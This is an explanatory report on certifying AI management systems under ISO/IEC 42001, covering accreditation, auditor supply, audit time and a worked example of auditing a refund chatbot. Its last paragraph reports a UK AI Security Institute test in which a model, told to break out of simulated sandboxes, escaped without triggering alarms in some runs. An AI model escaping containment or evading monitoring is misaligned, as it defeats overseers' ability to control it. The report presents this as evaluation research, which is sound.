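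This pilot also led to the recommendation to combine ISO/IEC 42001 with sector schemes in higher-risk uses. SCC took as its models the certification schemes for food safety and forestry products, which have testable criteria and sampling rules. According to Sartoretto, such schemes would reduce differences in interpretation and make witnessed audits more useful.

For example, to enforce the chatbot's limit of one misstated fee per thousand answers, a banking scheme could require a test of 3,000 randomly chosen questions with no errors. A chatbot with an error rate at or above that limit would pass at most about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000). Judith and the assessor watching her could then both see that 500 questions are too few, even if neither could do the calculation. Experts would do the difficult thinking once, when they wrote the scheme. But the rule would not help with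 a weakness in the test that they had not foreseen, such as the lack of questions in mixed languages.

The Canadian account is SCC's own, and it gives neither the number of audits in the pilot nor examples of what auditors missed. It is good evidence that SCC found the general standard insufficient for some uses, but it does not show how competent the auditors were.

In Britain, UKAS asked for expressions of interest in early 2024 and planned to begin assessments that autumn. By September 2025 it was witnessing audits in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India, and it reported that a first group of seven certification bodies was nearing completion. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November that BSI had become the first to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. ISOQAR, another participant, had also gained accreditation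 by March 2026 (Manufacturing Chemist, 2026).

Since the pilot ended, UKAS's regular operations team has managed the assessments, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. UKAS says the pilot laid the foundations for a consistent approach, but it does not appear to have published the nonconformities its assessors found or the changes they required. The pilot therefore shows that certification bodies can get through the process, but outsiders do not know whether their auditors noticed weak tests of AI systems.

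### Complaints, sanctions and the limits of sampling

Accreditation gives outsiders some power over a certification body. The bank can complain if it learns that the chatbot company's auditors never looked at test results, and the accreditation body can respond by witnessing another audit. ANAB can also monitor a certification body more closely if its business grows quickly or it accumulates complaints and nonconformities.

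Clients cannot easily avoid witnessed audits. If a client refuses one, ANAB's rules require the certification body to remove ANAB's symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate. The client cannot avoid this by moving to another ANAB-accredited certification body.

In serious cases ANAB can suspend a certification body's accreditation for a standard, which bars the body from issuing new accredited certificates for that standard. ANAB can also withdraw the accreditation altogether, and it publishes both suspensions and withdrawals. A certification body that depends on accredited certificates therefore has a strong reason to keep proper records, give its auditors enough time and avoid conflicts of interest, whereas an unaccredited body has no such supervisor.

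The weakness is that the accreditation body sees few audits. Suppose Judith's employer has 200 clients for ISO/IEC 42001 and audits each at least once a year. If ANAB witnesses one audit a year, it sees at most 0.5% of them. Over five years it would see five out of about 1,000, and if the employer has 20 auditors, most of them might never meet an assessor.

The sample is not random, so an accreditation body can choose a difficult client, an inexperienced auditor or an area with many complaints. But ANAB schedules its first assessments about 120 days in advance, which gives the auditors time to prepare. The certification body is not supposed to change the team, plan or length of the audit because of the visit, and must justify any change it makes.

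Assessors can look at many more audits by reading client files. But in a file review, they check whether the certification body followed its procedures, and they depend on what the auditors wrote down. Judith's file would list the 500-question test as evidence that the company met the requirement.

Most auditors are therefore checked mainly by their own employer. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to monitor their auditors' performance and periodically observe each of them on site, and the accreditation body checks that certification bodies do so. NABCB establishes a certification body's competence by assessing whether it conforms to ISO/IEC 42006, so the assessment still depends on the criteria that the certification body wrote itself.

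Accreditation bodies could also check auditors' conclusions. An IAF rule from 2013, summarized in IAS's *IAF MD 10* (2016), required them to consider a certification body's process for setting competence criteria, the resulting criteria and its evaluations of its staff. They also had to consider whether each part of the certification process had achieved its intended results. To check this, an accreditation body could ask an AI specialist to re-examine the evidence from ten completed audits, then compare the specialist's conclusions with the auditors'. This would test competence more directly than checking that an evaluation form is complete, and it would not require visits to the ten clients.

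### Certificates without accreditation

A certification body can lawfully sell certificates without accreditation, as long as it does not claim to be accredited and no law or contract requires accredited certification for that use. Some unaccredited certificates come from companies that never intend to be checked, while others are a normal result of how accreditation works.

A certification body needs clients before it can show an accreditation body how it certifies them. In *AC477* (2021), IAS, another American accreditation body, requires a certification body to have at least one certified customer in each field for which it seeks accreditation. In 2025, UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* asked certification bodies how many unaccredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates they had issued, and in which countries. UKAS evidently expected that some applicants had already issued such certificates.

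Such certificates can become accredited later. Once ANAB has accredited a certification body, clients whose audits ANAB witnessed can receive certificates with ANAB's symbol. The certification body's other existing clients must first pass a surveillance or recertification audit. The new certificate cannot be dated before the accreditation. But because a surveillance audit is shorter than a full audit, the client's only full audit may still be one that took place before the accreditation.

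An unaccredited certificate therefore does not necessarily come from a bad audit. The same auditors may have done the same work a few months before their employer gained accreditation. In Sartoretto's account, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certification body SCC accredited for AI, warned about cheap unaccredited offers because nobody independent has checked the certifier. Costa's company competes with those offers, but the point is correct. A buyer of an unaccredited certificate has to trust the certification body's own description of its competence.

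To find out whether the chatbot company's certificate is accredited, the bank can start with the symbols on it. A certificate counts as ANAB-accredited only if it carries ANAB's symbol. Accreditation applies to particular standards, so a certification body that UKAS has accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI. If one certificate covers several standards, ANAB requires it to show clearly which are outside the accreditation.

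The bank should then look up the certification body on the accreditation body's website and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS lists the organizations it has accredited by category, and ANAB also publishes suspensions and withdrawals. The bank can try looking up the certificate itself in IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited management-system certifications. Global ACI agreed in principle to take over the database.

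If the bank is still unsure, it can ask the certification body. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but it does not have to disclose how much its auditors know about AI.

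## Are there enough qualified auditors?

A certification body can only send the auditors it has, however demanding its criteria are. No one appears to publish a count of the people authorized to audit against ISO/IEC 42001, so any estimate has to start with the companies that employ them.

### How many certification bodies are accredited?

By the autumn of 2026, at least 12 certification bodies held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. The best evidence is in the accreditation bodies' own records, such as the schedules in which UKAS lists the standards each certification body is accredited for. The schedule that UKAS (2026) issued for BSI in April includes ISO/IEC 42001, as does TUV UK's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) from June. LRQA and ISOQAR have also announced UKAS accreditation. These four were among the seven bodies close to completing UKAS's pilot in September 2025. The other three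 were Intertek, NQA and Schellman, and 12 more organizations were working on their applications to UKAS.

The names of certifiers accredited by ANAB come from announcements. DEKRA reported its accreditation in *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), and DQS (2026) followed in February 2026. The accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation that April, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). ControlCase, Perry Johnson Registrars and Sensiba also report ANAB accreditation. Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, has accredited Bureau Veritas, according to the company's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026). With MHM Advisory in Canada, the total is 12.

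Adding up the accreditation bodies' directories would overcount certification companies, because some appear in several. BSI, for example, announced accreditation by the Dutch body RvA in December 2024 (BSI, 2024), by UKAS in November 2025 (BSI, 2025) and by ANAB in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). The three accreditations may well cover many of the same auditors.

Twelve is a minimum, and the true number is probably a good deal higher. But growth is uneven. India's accreditation body, NABCB, had 76 accredited certification bodies in May 2026, not counting those that certify only products or people, and was promoting its AI scheme to them as an opportunity. None of the four accreditations it granted that month was for AI, according to its *News Updates May 2026* (2026).

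Accreditation also takes time. ControlCase applied to ANAB for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in March 2025 and says it was accredited in August 2026, more than 16 months later. ANAB's list of applicants in November 2026 still included ControlCase among its six entries for the standard, so the list evidently lags. UKAS had six applicants by July 2024, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024). It granted its first accreditation about 16 months after that, although it was still working out its own procedures during that time. New certification bodies therefore cannot respond quickly to a rise in demand, but those already accredited can if they find more auditors.

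### How many certificates are there?

ISO's annual survey of certificates does not seem to cover AI yet. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary of the results, gives figures for 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. IAF CertSearch (2025) has published the survey's data from 1993 to 2024 on its website, but it does not appear to give a total for AI certificates there either. Its database does not include unaccredited certificates.

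The survey counted 96,709 certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. Quality certificates rose by 76% in the same year and workplace safety certificates nearly tripled, so much of the increase probably reflects more complete reporting. Still, security auditors regularly visit tens of thousands of organizations, and they are the people most likely to become AI auditors.

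### Who says there is a shortage?

When the standard for AI auditors came out in July 2025, BSI (2025) listed "the shortage of qualified auditors in the AI market" among the problems the standard addresses, but gave no figure. BSI sells these audits and already had its Dutch accreditation, so it benefits if buyers believe that qualified auditors are rare and that the rest of the market is a "wild west". In the same statement, BSI mentioned hundreds of British firms that offer AI assurance. Its complaint is therefore that too few of the people selling these services are qualified, which is harder to measure than a lack of sellers.

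The UK government has less of a commercial motive, although it does want the industry to grow. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain. Most are probably not independent auditors, since third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market. Those firms, especially the smaller ones, told the government they struggle to attract and keep people with the full range of skills, which can include machine learning, law and AI governance.

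For the roadmap, the British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, studied what AI auditors need to know. They found that governance auditors rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train their own auditors because the available courses are expensive or of little practical use, and newcomers have no clear route into the work. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is closer to a governance auditor than a technical assessor, so a firm could have plenty of governance auditors and still lack anyone who can judge a test.

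The roadmap also noted that no UKAS-accredited organization issued a certification of competence in AI assurance. That changed in August 2026, when UKAS extended PECB's accreditation to its ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor credential. TRECCERT, another company that certifies professionals, has ANAB accreditation for a credential of the same name.

There is still no agreed definition of a qualified auditor, so people who agree on how many auditors there are may disagree about how many are qualified. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, whose members include BSI and UKAS, to write a skills and competencies framework for AI assurance and a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium will run for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

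Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), a survey of AI employers that the UK government commissioned from the consultancy, gives a more mixed picture. It describes a "critical skills gap", but the share of employers with at least one hard-to-fill AI vacancy had fallen from 69% in 2020 to 35%. Employers also blamed a lack of technical skills much less often (30% of those who gave reasons, down from 65%). These results suggest that hiring people who know AI has become easier, at least for companies that build it. However, the survey had only 119 respondents, a self-selected 3% of the organizations invited, and most of them develop AI products, so it provides little direct evidence about auditors.

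### Why does the supply grow slowly?

A certification body that wants to hire Martin, the evaluator of language models, has to compete with companies that want him to keep testing models. In Gardiner & Theobald's survey, 24 of the 64 employers who explained their difficulties mentioned competition from other employers, and 16 mentioned pay. Specialists and leaders accounted for 86% of the hard-to-fill vacancies. An AI company can also offer Martin work he already knows how to do, while at the certification body he would start as a trainee.

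A trainee auditor needs clients for his supervised audits, and a certification body with three AI clients can offer few audits and few experienced supervisors. He could train on quality or security audits instead, but he may not see that as a good career move.

Judith, the information-security auditor, is much easier to recruit because she already has the audit experience and may be visiting the same clients. Certification bodies openly rely on people like her. DQS says it draws on its experience with ISO/IEC 27001 in its AI audits, and Aprio's accreditation extends an existing ISO certification programme. TUV USA applied to ANAB for accreditation in information security and AI on the same day in November 2026.

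This is a sensible way to start, but security specialists are in limited supply too. Gardiner & Theobald cite an earlier government survey in which 70% of cybersecurity firms had a hard-to-fill vacancy, twice the share they found among AI employers. Unless a certification body hires more people, the time Judith spends on AI audits will reduce the time she has for security audits.

### How many clients can the auditors serve?

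A simple model helps to show which shortage matters. The number of clients that a group of auditors can serve is

auditors × audit days per auditor per year × 3 ÷ auditor days per client over three years

An auditor day is one working day of one auditor. The inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration, since the real figures are either unpublished or vary with the client:

- 100 auditors, who do nothing but AI audits;
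- 120 audit days a year for each of them, with the rest of the year going to travel, training, leave and office work;
- 20 auditor days per client over three years, made up of 12 for the initial audit and four for each of two surveillance audits.

The 100 auditors then have 36,000 audit days over three years, which is enough for 1,800 clients. In the first year of a new market they could take on only 1,000, because every client needs the 12-day audit that year. If they are mostly security auditors who spend a quarter of their audit days on AI, they could handle only 450 clients over the three years.

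Suppose only some of the 100 auditors have hands-on experience building or testing AI. The number of clients the 100 could serve then depends on how much of each audit requires that experience. The table shows this number, again assuming that all 100 work full time on AI.

| Auditors with hands-on experience | Needed for all 20 days | Needed for 10 days | Needed for 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
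| 20 | 360 | 720 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 180 | 360 | 900 |
| 5 | 90 | 180 | 450 |

If every auditor on every visit had to be someone like Martin, a group with five such people could serve only 90 clients. But much of an audit, such as checking who approved a policy, does not require him. If a specialist is needed for four days out of 20, 20 specialists among 100 auditors are enough, and any more would not increase the number of clients. The specialists do not have to be auditors, because a certification body can bring them in as technical experts.

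The model is too optimistic in treating specialists as interchangeable. An expert in medical imaging may be of little use in auditing the chatbot company. Distance and language matter too, since more than a third of the information-security certificates in the 2024 survey were in China. A certification body would need some spare capacity to have the right person available in the right place.

### Are auditors scarce, or is technical depth?

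If one in ten holders of an information-security certificate also wanted one for AI, there would be about 9,700 clients. Under the same assumptions, serving them would take roughly 540 full-time auditors. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but perhaps not unreasonably high, since 26% of the organizations in BSI's own research reported taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001.

If security audits also take 20 auditor days per client, about 5,400 full-time auditors already do that work, and a tenth of their time would cover the AI audits. This supports the view that ordinary auditors are plentiful, or soon will be. They still have to qualify for AI audits, so BSI could well have been right about a shortage in 2025. But a growing market can overcome that delay in a few years, and the training is easy to buy now that personal credentials are on offer.

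There are probably enough people in the world with the necessary technical skills, but few of them have a reason to work for a certification body. If each of the 9,700 clients needed four days of a specialist's time, certification bodies would need about 110 full-time specialists worldwide. If specialists had to do half of each audit, they would need about 270. Both numbers are small compared with the 12,500 people who work in AI assurance in Britain alone, even if only a small minority of those people can design a good test.

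The certification bodies don't have much reason to hire specialists either, since they set the depth of their own competence criteria. The chatbot company would notice a shortage of ordinary auditors, because it would wait longer or pay more for its audit. But if specialists are scarce, its certification body can send Judith without Martin and still issue the certificate on time. Employers' reports of unfilled vacancies wouldn't show this shortage either, because they cover only jobs that employers decided to create.

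Requiring every audit team to include someone who has tested AI systems would expose the shortage of qualified auditors. Certification bodies would have to compete with AI companies on pay, and clients would probably face higher fees and longer waits at first. A sector scheme could set this requirement, as could a bank that buys enough chatbots to insist on it.

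## What do auditors examine in the days they have?

How much an information-security auditor like Judith can learn about a client's AI depends on the evidence she examines and the time she has, as well as on her knowledge. ISO/IEC 42006 has detailed rules for audit time but leaves the choice of evidence largely to the auditors.

Suppose Judith's next client is a firm of 20 people that builds a customer-service chatbot for online shops. In 2% of chats, the chatbot gives shoppers wrong advice about refunds. For example, it says they have 30 days to return a discounted item when the shop allows only 14. Judith does not know about this fault when she arrives.

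### Stage 1: the system on paper

In stage 1, the auditors obtain the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and study the design of the AI management system (AIMS). Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, they must understand how the design fits the client's organization, risk assessment, AI policy and information-security objectives. They also assess how the client handles regional and regulatory requirements, so they can choose the stage 2 evidence according to risk.

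LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note from the British certification body to its clients, describes an audit visit that usually lasts two days. The auditor talks to top management, confirms the client's role toward its AI systems, and reviews the risk assessment, the statement of applicability (SoA), the measurement plans and the internal audit records.

The Statement of Applicability (SoA) is an obvious place to start because it lists the controls the client has excluded. Matt Davies, an executive at a compliance-software company, says in SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* that auditors always check it first. He regularly sees a strong AI policy alongside an SoA that marks half the controls "not applicable" without any evidence.

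At the refund-chatbot firm, Judith would look for a risk assessment that mentions wrong advice, a limit on how much wrong advice the firm accepts, and a testing procedure. A limit of 1%, for example, would give her something definite to check in stage 2. If the firm has set no limit, she can already warn it that this may become a nonconformity.

### Stage 2: the system in practice

In stage 2, the auditors check that the client has put the AIMS into practice and confirm that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires them to determine whether the client has identified the controls it needs for its risks and has achieved its AIMS objectives. So if one of the firm's objectives is to keep wrong advice below 1% of chats, Judith has to determine whether the firm has met that objective.

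Auditors work by sampling. They might follow three releases of the chatbot from first test to final approval and leave out the others. They must verify what they learn before it counts as evidence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to use interviews, observation and records, and explicitly allows other methods. Judith could put questions to the chatbot herself or watch an engineer run the firm's tests, but no rule requires her to do either.

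ISO/IEC 42006 adds nothing specific to AI on this point. JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, a draft Japanese edition of the complete standard, shows that the clause on conducting audits only applies the general rules. An earlier international draft had a subclause called "Specific elements of the AIMS audit", but a marked-up copy from ISO shows that the final draft's contents list omits it. It is unclear from the heading alone whether the subclause would have required tests.

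LRQA's note uses the term "functional testing" for tests of documentation requirements, controls, committees, risk assessment, reporting and complaint handling. An auditor could test a release control, for instance, by checking whether the firm had stopped every release that failed its tests. LRQA also takes a representative sample of the controls that affect product quality, taking into account the number of AI products or users. This does not rule out tests of the chatbot itself, but the note does not mention any.

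### The client's own tests and logs

ISO/IEC 42001 makes testing the client's job. Three of its controls and a general clause on measurement cover verification (whether a system meets its specification), validation (whether it suits its intended use), and what happens after release.

| Requirement | What the client must do | What the auditor normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Define and document the measures and the criteria for their use | Test plans, results and release approvals |
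| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Define and document what continued operation needs, including performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Monitoring reports and the decisions that followed |
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Decide when to record events, at least while the system is in use | Log settings and some recorded chats |
| Clause 9.1, measurement | Decide what to measure, when, and by methods that give valid results | Figures reported to management and the evidence behind them |

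Clause 9.1 applies to every client, even one that has excluded the three controls. Judith needs a specific requirement to record a nonconformity and cannot just object that the firm should have tested more. The clause requires valid results, so it may be her best argument against a bad test.

She would not normally repeat the tests, because she is auditing the firm's management, not its chatbot. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), a proposal for getting more information out of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, likewise notes that such an audit does not validate a system's technical safety or security.

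Impartiality rules also bar a certification body from conducting internal audits for a client it certifies, even under another name, and from recommending specific solutions for the client's AI systems. Judith could ask the chatbot questions to gather evidence, but she could not write the firm a better set of test questions.

### How many auditor days does a client get?

The number of auditor days depends first on how many people at the client are involved in the life cycle of its AI systems, and then on the client's role. Sensiba, an American audit firm that certifies organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, has published the table from ISO/IEC 42006 for clients with up to 175 such people. Some of its rows are:

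| People involved in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 86–125 | 12 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Sensiba's figures all match the full table in the Japanese draft, which goes up to 28 days for a producer with 10,700 people. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) published the final edition, *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026), in August 2026. According to its preface, it has the same technical content as the international standard. The earlier estimate of auditor numbers assumed a 12-day initial audit, which would suit a producer with 86 to 125 people.

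However, Sensiba's explanation differs from the standard in two places. It puts AI developers in the same column as providers, but the standard's column is only for providers. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) lists developers as a kind of producer. For a team of 20, the choice of column changes the audit from 7 days to 4.5. Sensiba also advises clients to count outside vendors. The standard counts employees and contract staff but leaves out external service providers, so engineers at the company that supplies the chatbot's language model would not count.

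An auditor day has eight hours. The total audit time covers both stages, the team's internal discussions and writing the report, but not travel. If the auditors find nonconformities, the certification body schedules any extra time they need to evaluate the corrections. Time on site, in person or by remote connection, should normally make up at least 70% of the total. Each year's surveillance should take about a third as long as the initial audit, and recertification at least two-thirds as long.

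The standards are unclear on whether the time of a technical expert such as Martin, the evaluator of language models, counts toward the duration of an audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes experts' time, so his day would be added to the auditors' days. But ISO/IEC 42006 describes the calculated time as relating to the audit team and any technical experts on site. A certification body could take this to mean that a day of Martin's time is deducted from Judith's.

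The figures closely follow those for information security. Intertek, another certification body, has a table of audit days for ISO/IEC 27001 that is identical to the column for AI producers at every size. The note on the 70% rule also cites experience with information-security audits. The committee therefore probably borrowed the times instead of measuring how long it takes to audit an AI system. Few such audits had taken place, so it may have had no other option.

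An AI audit can be much shorter than a security audit of the same company. European Accreditation's *Question 35.3 ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018) shows that the calculation for the security standard starts from everyone who works under the organization's control. A company with 200 employees, 20 of whom work on AI, would start at 14 days for a company-wide security audit and 7 days for an AI audit as a producer.

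### Does a riskier system get more time?

The certification body may not use the table alone. It must also consider five factors, and an annex with optional guidance suggests how many days to add for each:

| Factor | Suggested addition |
|---|---|
| Regulatory frameworks | 1 day for each additional one |
| AI systems | 1–2 days for each one beyond five, and 0.5–1 day for each additional type |
| AI systems with a high-risk or sensitive purpose | 0.5–2 days for each high-risk system or additional sensitive one |
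| Contracts with third parties | 0.1 day for each one beyond five, up to 2 days |
| Controls beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 | 0.1 day each, up to 2 days |

Only the factor for high-risk and sensitive purposes measures risk directly, and the other four mostly measure complexity. The mandatory annex on audit time also calls for more time when a client's AI systems affect people's health and safety, but does not specify how much.

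The examples in the optional guidance are less demanding than its table. One describes a company that uses an AI system to track the working hours and efficiency of 10,500 employees in Australia and Spain. Because 427 people are involved in the AI life cycle, the audit starts at 11 days. The company's second regulatory framework adds a day, but the system's sensitive purpose adds none, because the example treats one such purpose as included in the 11 days.

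In another example, five people develop and use a high-risk image-recognition system for medical devices. Additional regulations, a second type of AI, outside suppliers and extra controls lengthen the audit from 6.5 to 10.3 days, but the system's high-risk purpose again adds no time.

The guidance offers another method, in which the certification body scores the client's business and AI systems and can use the scores to shorten the audit by up to 30% or lengthen it by up to 100%. This method leaves room to add more time for risk, but two certification bodies could both follow the guidance and offer the same client quite different amounts of time.

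Starting with headcount makes sense because the annex is meant to provide a method that relies on verifiable facts and is simple enough to give comparable results. If certification bodies could freely estimate how difficult each client is to audit, those competing on price would be tempted to rate every client as easy. But headcount is a poor guide to the effects of AI. None of the five factors measures how many people use a system, how often its owner changes it or how hard it is to test. The refund-chatbot firm would get the same audit time whether its chatbot served a thousand shoppers a month or a million.

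For high-risk and sensitive systems, the certification body must agree with the client on extra surveillance after certification, covering the client's own monitoring. For example, they can choose measurements for the client to report, and a change in these could lead to an additional audit. This rule comes closer than any other on audit time to following an AI system's behavior between visits, although the client still does the measuring.

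### Dividing the time at the refund-chatbot firm

All 20 people at the firm work on its chatbot, which the firm builds, sells to shops and uses to answer its own customers. Because the firm has several roles, it gets 9.5 auditor days. It would have got 4.5 if the certification body had classified it only as a provider. The guidance would add no more days, because the firm has one AI system, one regulatory framework and few suppliers.

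The rules do not divide the days among tasks. A plausible plan would be:

| Task | Auditor days |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 2 |
| Opening and closing meetings, discussions within the team | 0.5 |
| Leadership, internal audits and management review | 1 |
| Risk and impact assessments | 1.5 |
| Data, suppliers and staff competence | 1 |
| Testing and release of new versions | 1 |
| Monitoring, event logs, complaints and incidents | 1 |
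| Planning and report | 1.5 |
| Total | 9.5 |

Judith would spend about two days on the records most likely to reveal the fault, which is reasonable given how much else she has to cover. Surve and colleagues divided clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions for an auditor. Spread evenly, 9.5 days would allow just under half an hour per question, including report writing, and 4.5 days would allow about 14 minutes.

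Several records could lead her to the wrong refund advice, but each could also miss it:

| Record | When it would reveal the fault | When it would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | The test compares answers about refunds with the shops' current policies | The test has no questions about discounted items, or its answer key is out of date |
| Monitoring report | Staff regularly check a sample of chats for mistakes | The firm measures only customer satisfaction, and shoppers like hearing that they have 30 days |
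| Complaints | Shops pass on complaints about refused refunds | Shoppers complain to the shops, which never tell the firm |
| Event logs | Somebody compares the recorded chats with the refund policies | Nobody reads the chats |
| Change records | They show that a shop changed its policy and nobody updated the chatbot | The shop never told the firm about the change |

### When would the audit pass anyway?

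The firm could pass because it has decided to tolerate the fault. Suppose it accepts wrong advice in up to 3% of chats, has measured 2%, and can show that its management approved the limit. Judith can ask whether the firm considered the effect on shoppers, but if its risk and impact assessments support the limit, she has little basis for a nonconformity. The firm then deserves its certificate, even though its chatbot misinforms some shoppers.

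The firm could also pass because it has not noticed the fault. Suppose the limit is 1% and the latest test found errors in 0.4% of answers because it included no questions about discounted items. To discover the problem, Judith would have to ask how the firm chose its test questions and compare them with what shoppers ask.

Or the firm may have found the fault and started to correct it, which is what the standard intends an AIMS to achieve. If Judith still finds a minor nonconformity, such as a missing deadline, the certification body can accept the firm's plan to correct it and issue the certificate while the chatbot is still giving wrong advice.

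If the firm had measured 2% against its own limit of 1% for months and done nothing, Judith could record a nonconformity for failing to act on the result. LRQA would classify the nonconformity as major if it raised significant doubt about the firm's ability to achieve its objectives, and would then delay approval until a follow-up audit. The chatbot is equally wrong in all four cases, but only in this last one has the firm clearly failed to manage it.

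The wrong advice might also break consumer law. The audit has to determine whether the AIMS can ensure that the firm meets its legal obligations, but according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. Judith would check how the firm identifies the laws that apply to it and makes sure it follows them, but she would not have to compare the chatbot's answers with the law.

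Trying out the chatbot for a few minutes could expose a consistent fault, though a handful of questions would probably miss random mistakes. If the chatbot is always wrong about discounted items, for example, a single question about one would reveal the fault. Judith might think of that question after reading a complaint or a shop's refund policy. She could then check whether the firm's test contained anything similar and, if not, record that the firm's method of measurement does not give valid results. This would easily fit into the two days she has for testing and monitoring.

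### What if the client withholds its code or data?

Before the audit, the certification body must ask the client whether any information about its AIMS is too confidential or sensitive for the auditors to review. The examples in ISO/IEC 42006 are source code, raw data and records about the design and effectiveness of controls. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the AIMS adequately without the information. If not, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. The certification body and the client must also agree on how to protect trade secrets and other sensitive material.

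The refund-chatbot firm might withhold its source code because competitors could copy it, and its chats because they contain shoppers' names and orders. Judith probably doesn't need the code, since reading it would take a lot of her time and is unlikely to show her how often a language model misstates a refund policy.

The chats matter much more, because they show what the chatbot told real shoppers and do not depend on the questions the firm chose for its tests. The certification body could ask for chats with the names removed, or have Judith read them on the firm's computer. If the body accepted a monthly summary instead, she would see only the mistakes that the firm had counted.

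ISO/IEC 42006 does not define when an audit is still adequate if the client withholds information. The certification body has to judge this, which requires knowing which evidence matters for a given AI system, so a lack of expertise can affect the audit before it begins. The certification body also has a commercial reason to be lenient, because insisting on access could delay the audit or drive the client to a competitor. The standard's list of what a certificate must contain includes the version of the statement of applicability but no mention of what the client withheld.

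Even if the firm cooperates fully, it cannot show Judith the code or training data behind its language model, because it rents the model from a supplier. The auditors must ensure that the client has included such outside services in its risk assessment. Judith could also ask for the supply contract and for the firm's tests of the finished chatbot, which show the combined effect of the supplier's model and the firm's own instructions.

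### The case for reading documents

From the firm's records, auditors can learn whether anyone tested earlier versions of the chatbot, who saw the results and whether a bad result ever stopped a release. Testing the chatbot can't reveal this, because a test covers one version and one set of questions. If the firm releases a new version every two weeks, a test in March may reveal little about the chatbot that shoppers use in November, whereas a release procedure that reliably catches mistakes protects shoppers all year.

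An auditor can check much of this by following a single incident. Suppose a shopper complained that a shop had refused a refund the chatbot had promised. Judith asks for the complaint, the recorded chat and the version of the chatbot that produced it. She then looks up who approved that version, what the tests had shown, who investigated the complaint and whether anyone added a similar question to the next test. If the firm cannot find the chat, or nobody was responsible for the investigation, she has found a weakness that could affect how the firm handles every other kind of mistake. This requires persistence and a good understanding of how organizations work, which experienced auditors like Judith probably have.

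Some serious failures also lie partly outside the AI system. Surve and colleagues discuss an October 2023 accident in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, but then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. It had lost track of the pedestrian and selected an unsafe maneuver, faults that technical tests might have revealed. But investigators also found deficiencies in Cruise's communication and incident reporting, which no test of the car would have uncovered.

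However, a company can satisfy a requirement without doing the work very well. Surve and colleagues invented a company that operates autonomous vehicles and scored its audit records, first for conformity and then for how mature each practice was in relation to the risk. They found that 89.9% of the records conformed, but only 34.3% of those reached the highest category of assurance. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions of the category. Because the scoring rules were also invented, these numbers cannot show how common the problem is among real companies, but they illustrate how much the quality of the work can vary among records that pass.

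Documents are also least useful where the client has never looked. If nobody at the refund-chatbot firm has checked its advice on discounted items, no report will contain the 2% figure, and Judith can find the problem only by noticing that the check is missing. Surve and colleagues suggest using audit evidence to decide where a system needs deeper technical testing. Judith could do this even if she can't measure the error rate herself. If she records that the firm's test leaves out discounted items, the firm has to find out why and correct the omission, which will probably mean testing those answers for the first time.

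## What does it take to judge how an AI system behaves?

Suppose the refund-chatbot firm has to correct its test and hires Martin, the evaluator of language models, to do it. His method is behavioral testing, which means running an AI system on chosen inputs or tasks and measuring what it does. The work has six steps:

1. State the claim that the test should support.
2. Choose tasks that represent how people will use and misuse the system.
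3. Run enough trials.
4. Grade the outputs.
5. Estimate how uncertain the result is.
6. Repeat the test after each change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

A mistake in any of these steps can make a bad chatbot look good.

### A claim that a test can support

The firm wants to know whether its chatbot "gives good advice", which is too vague to test. Martin narrows this to the claim that the version released in March, with its current instructions, gives wrong refund advice in fewer than 1% of chats. He and the firm also have to agree on what counts as wrong. If a shop takes back discounted items for 14 days, "30 days" is plainly wrong, but they still have to decide how to count "usually 30 days" or an answer that leaves out the deadline.

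A rate also needs a clear denominator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, told several models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In the weakest sandbox, the model refused to try in 64% of runs and escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the rest. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The 45% better measures how well the model can escape, while the 16% better measures how often it does so when told to.

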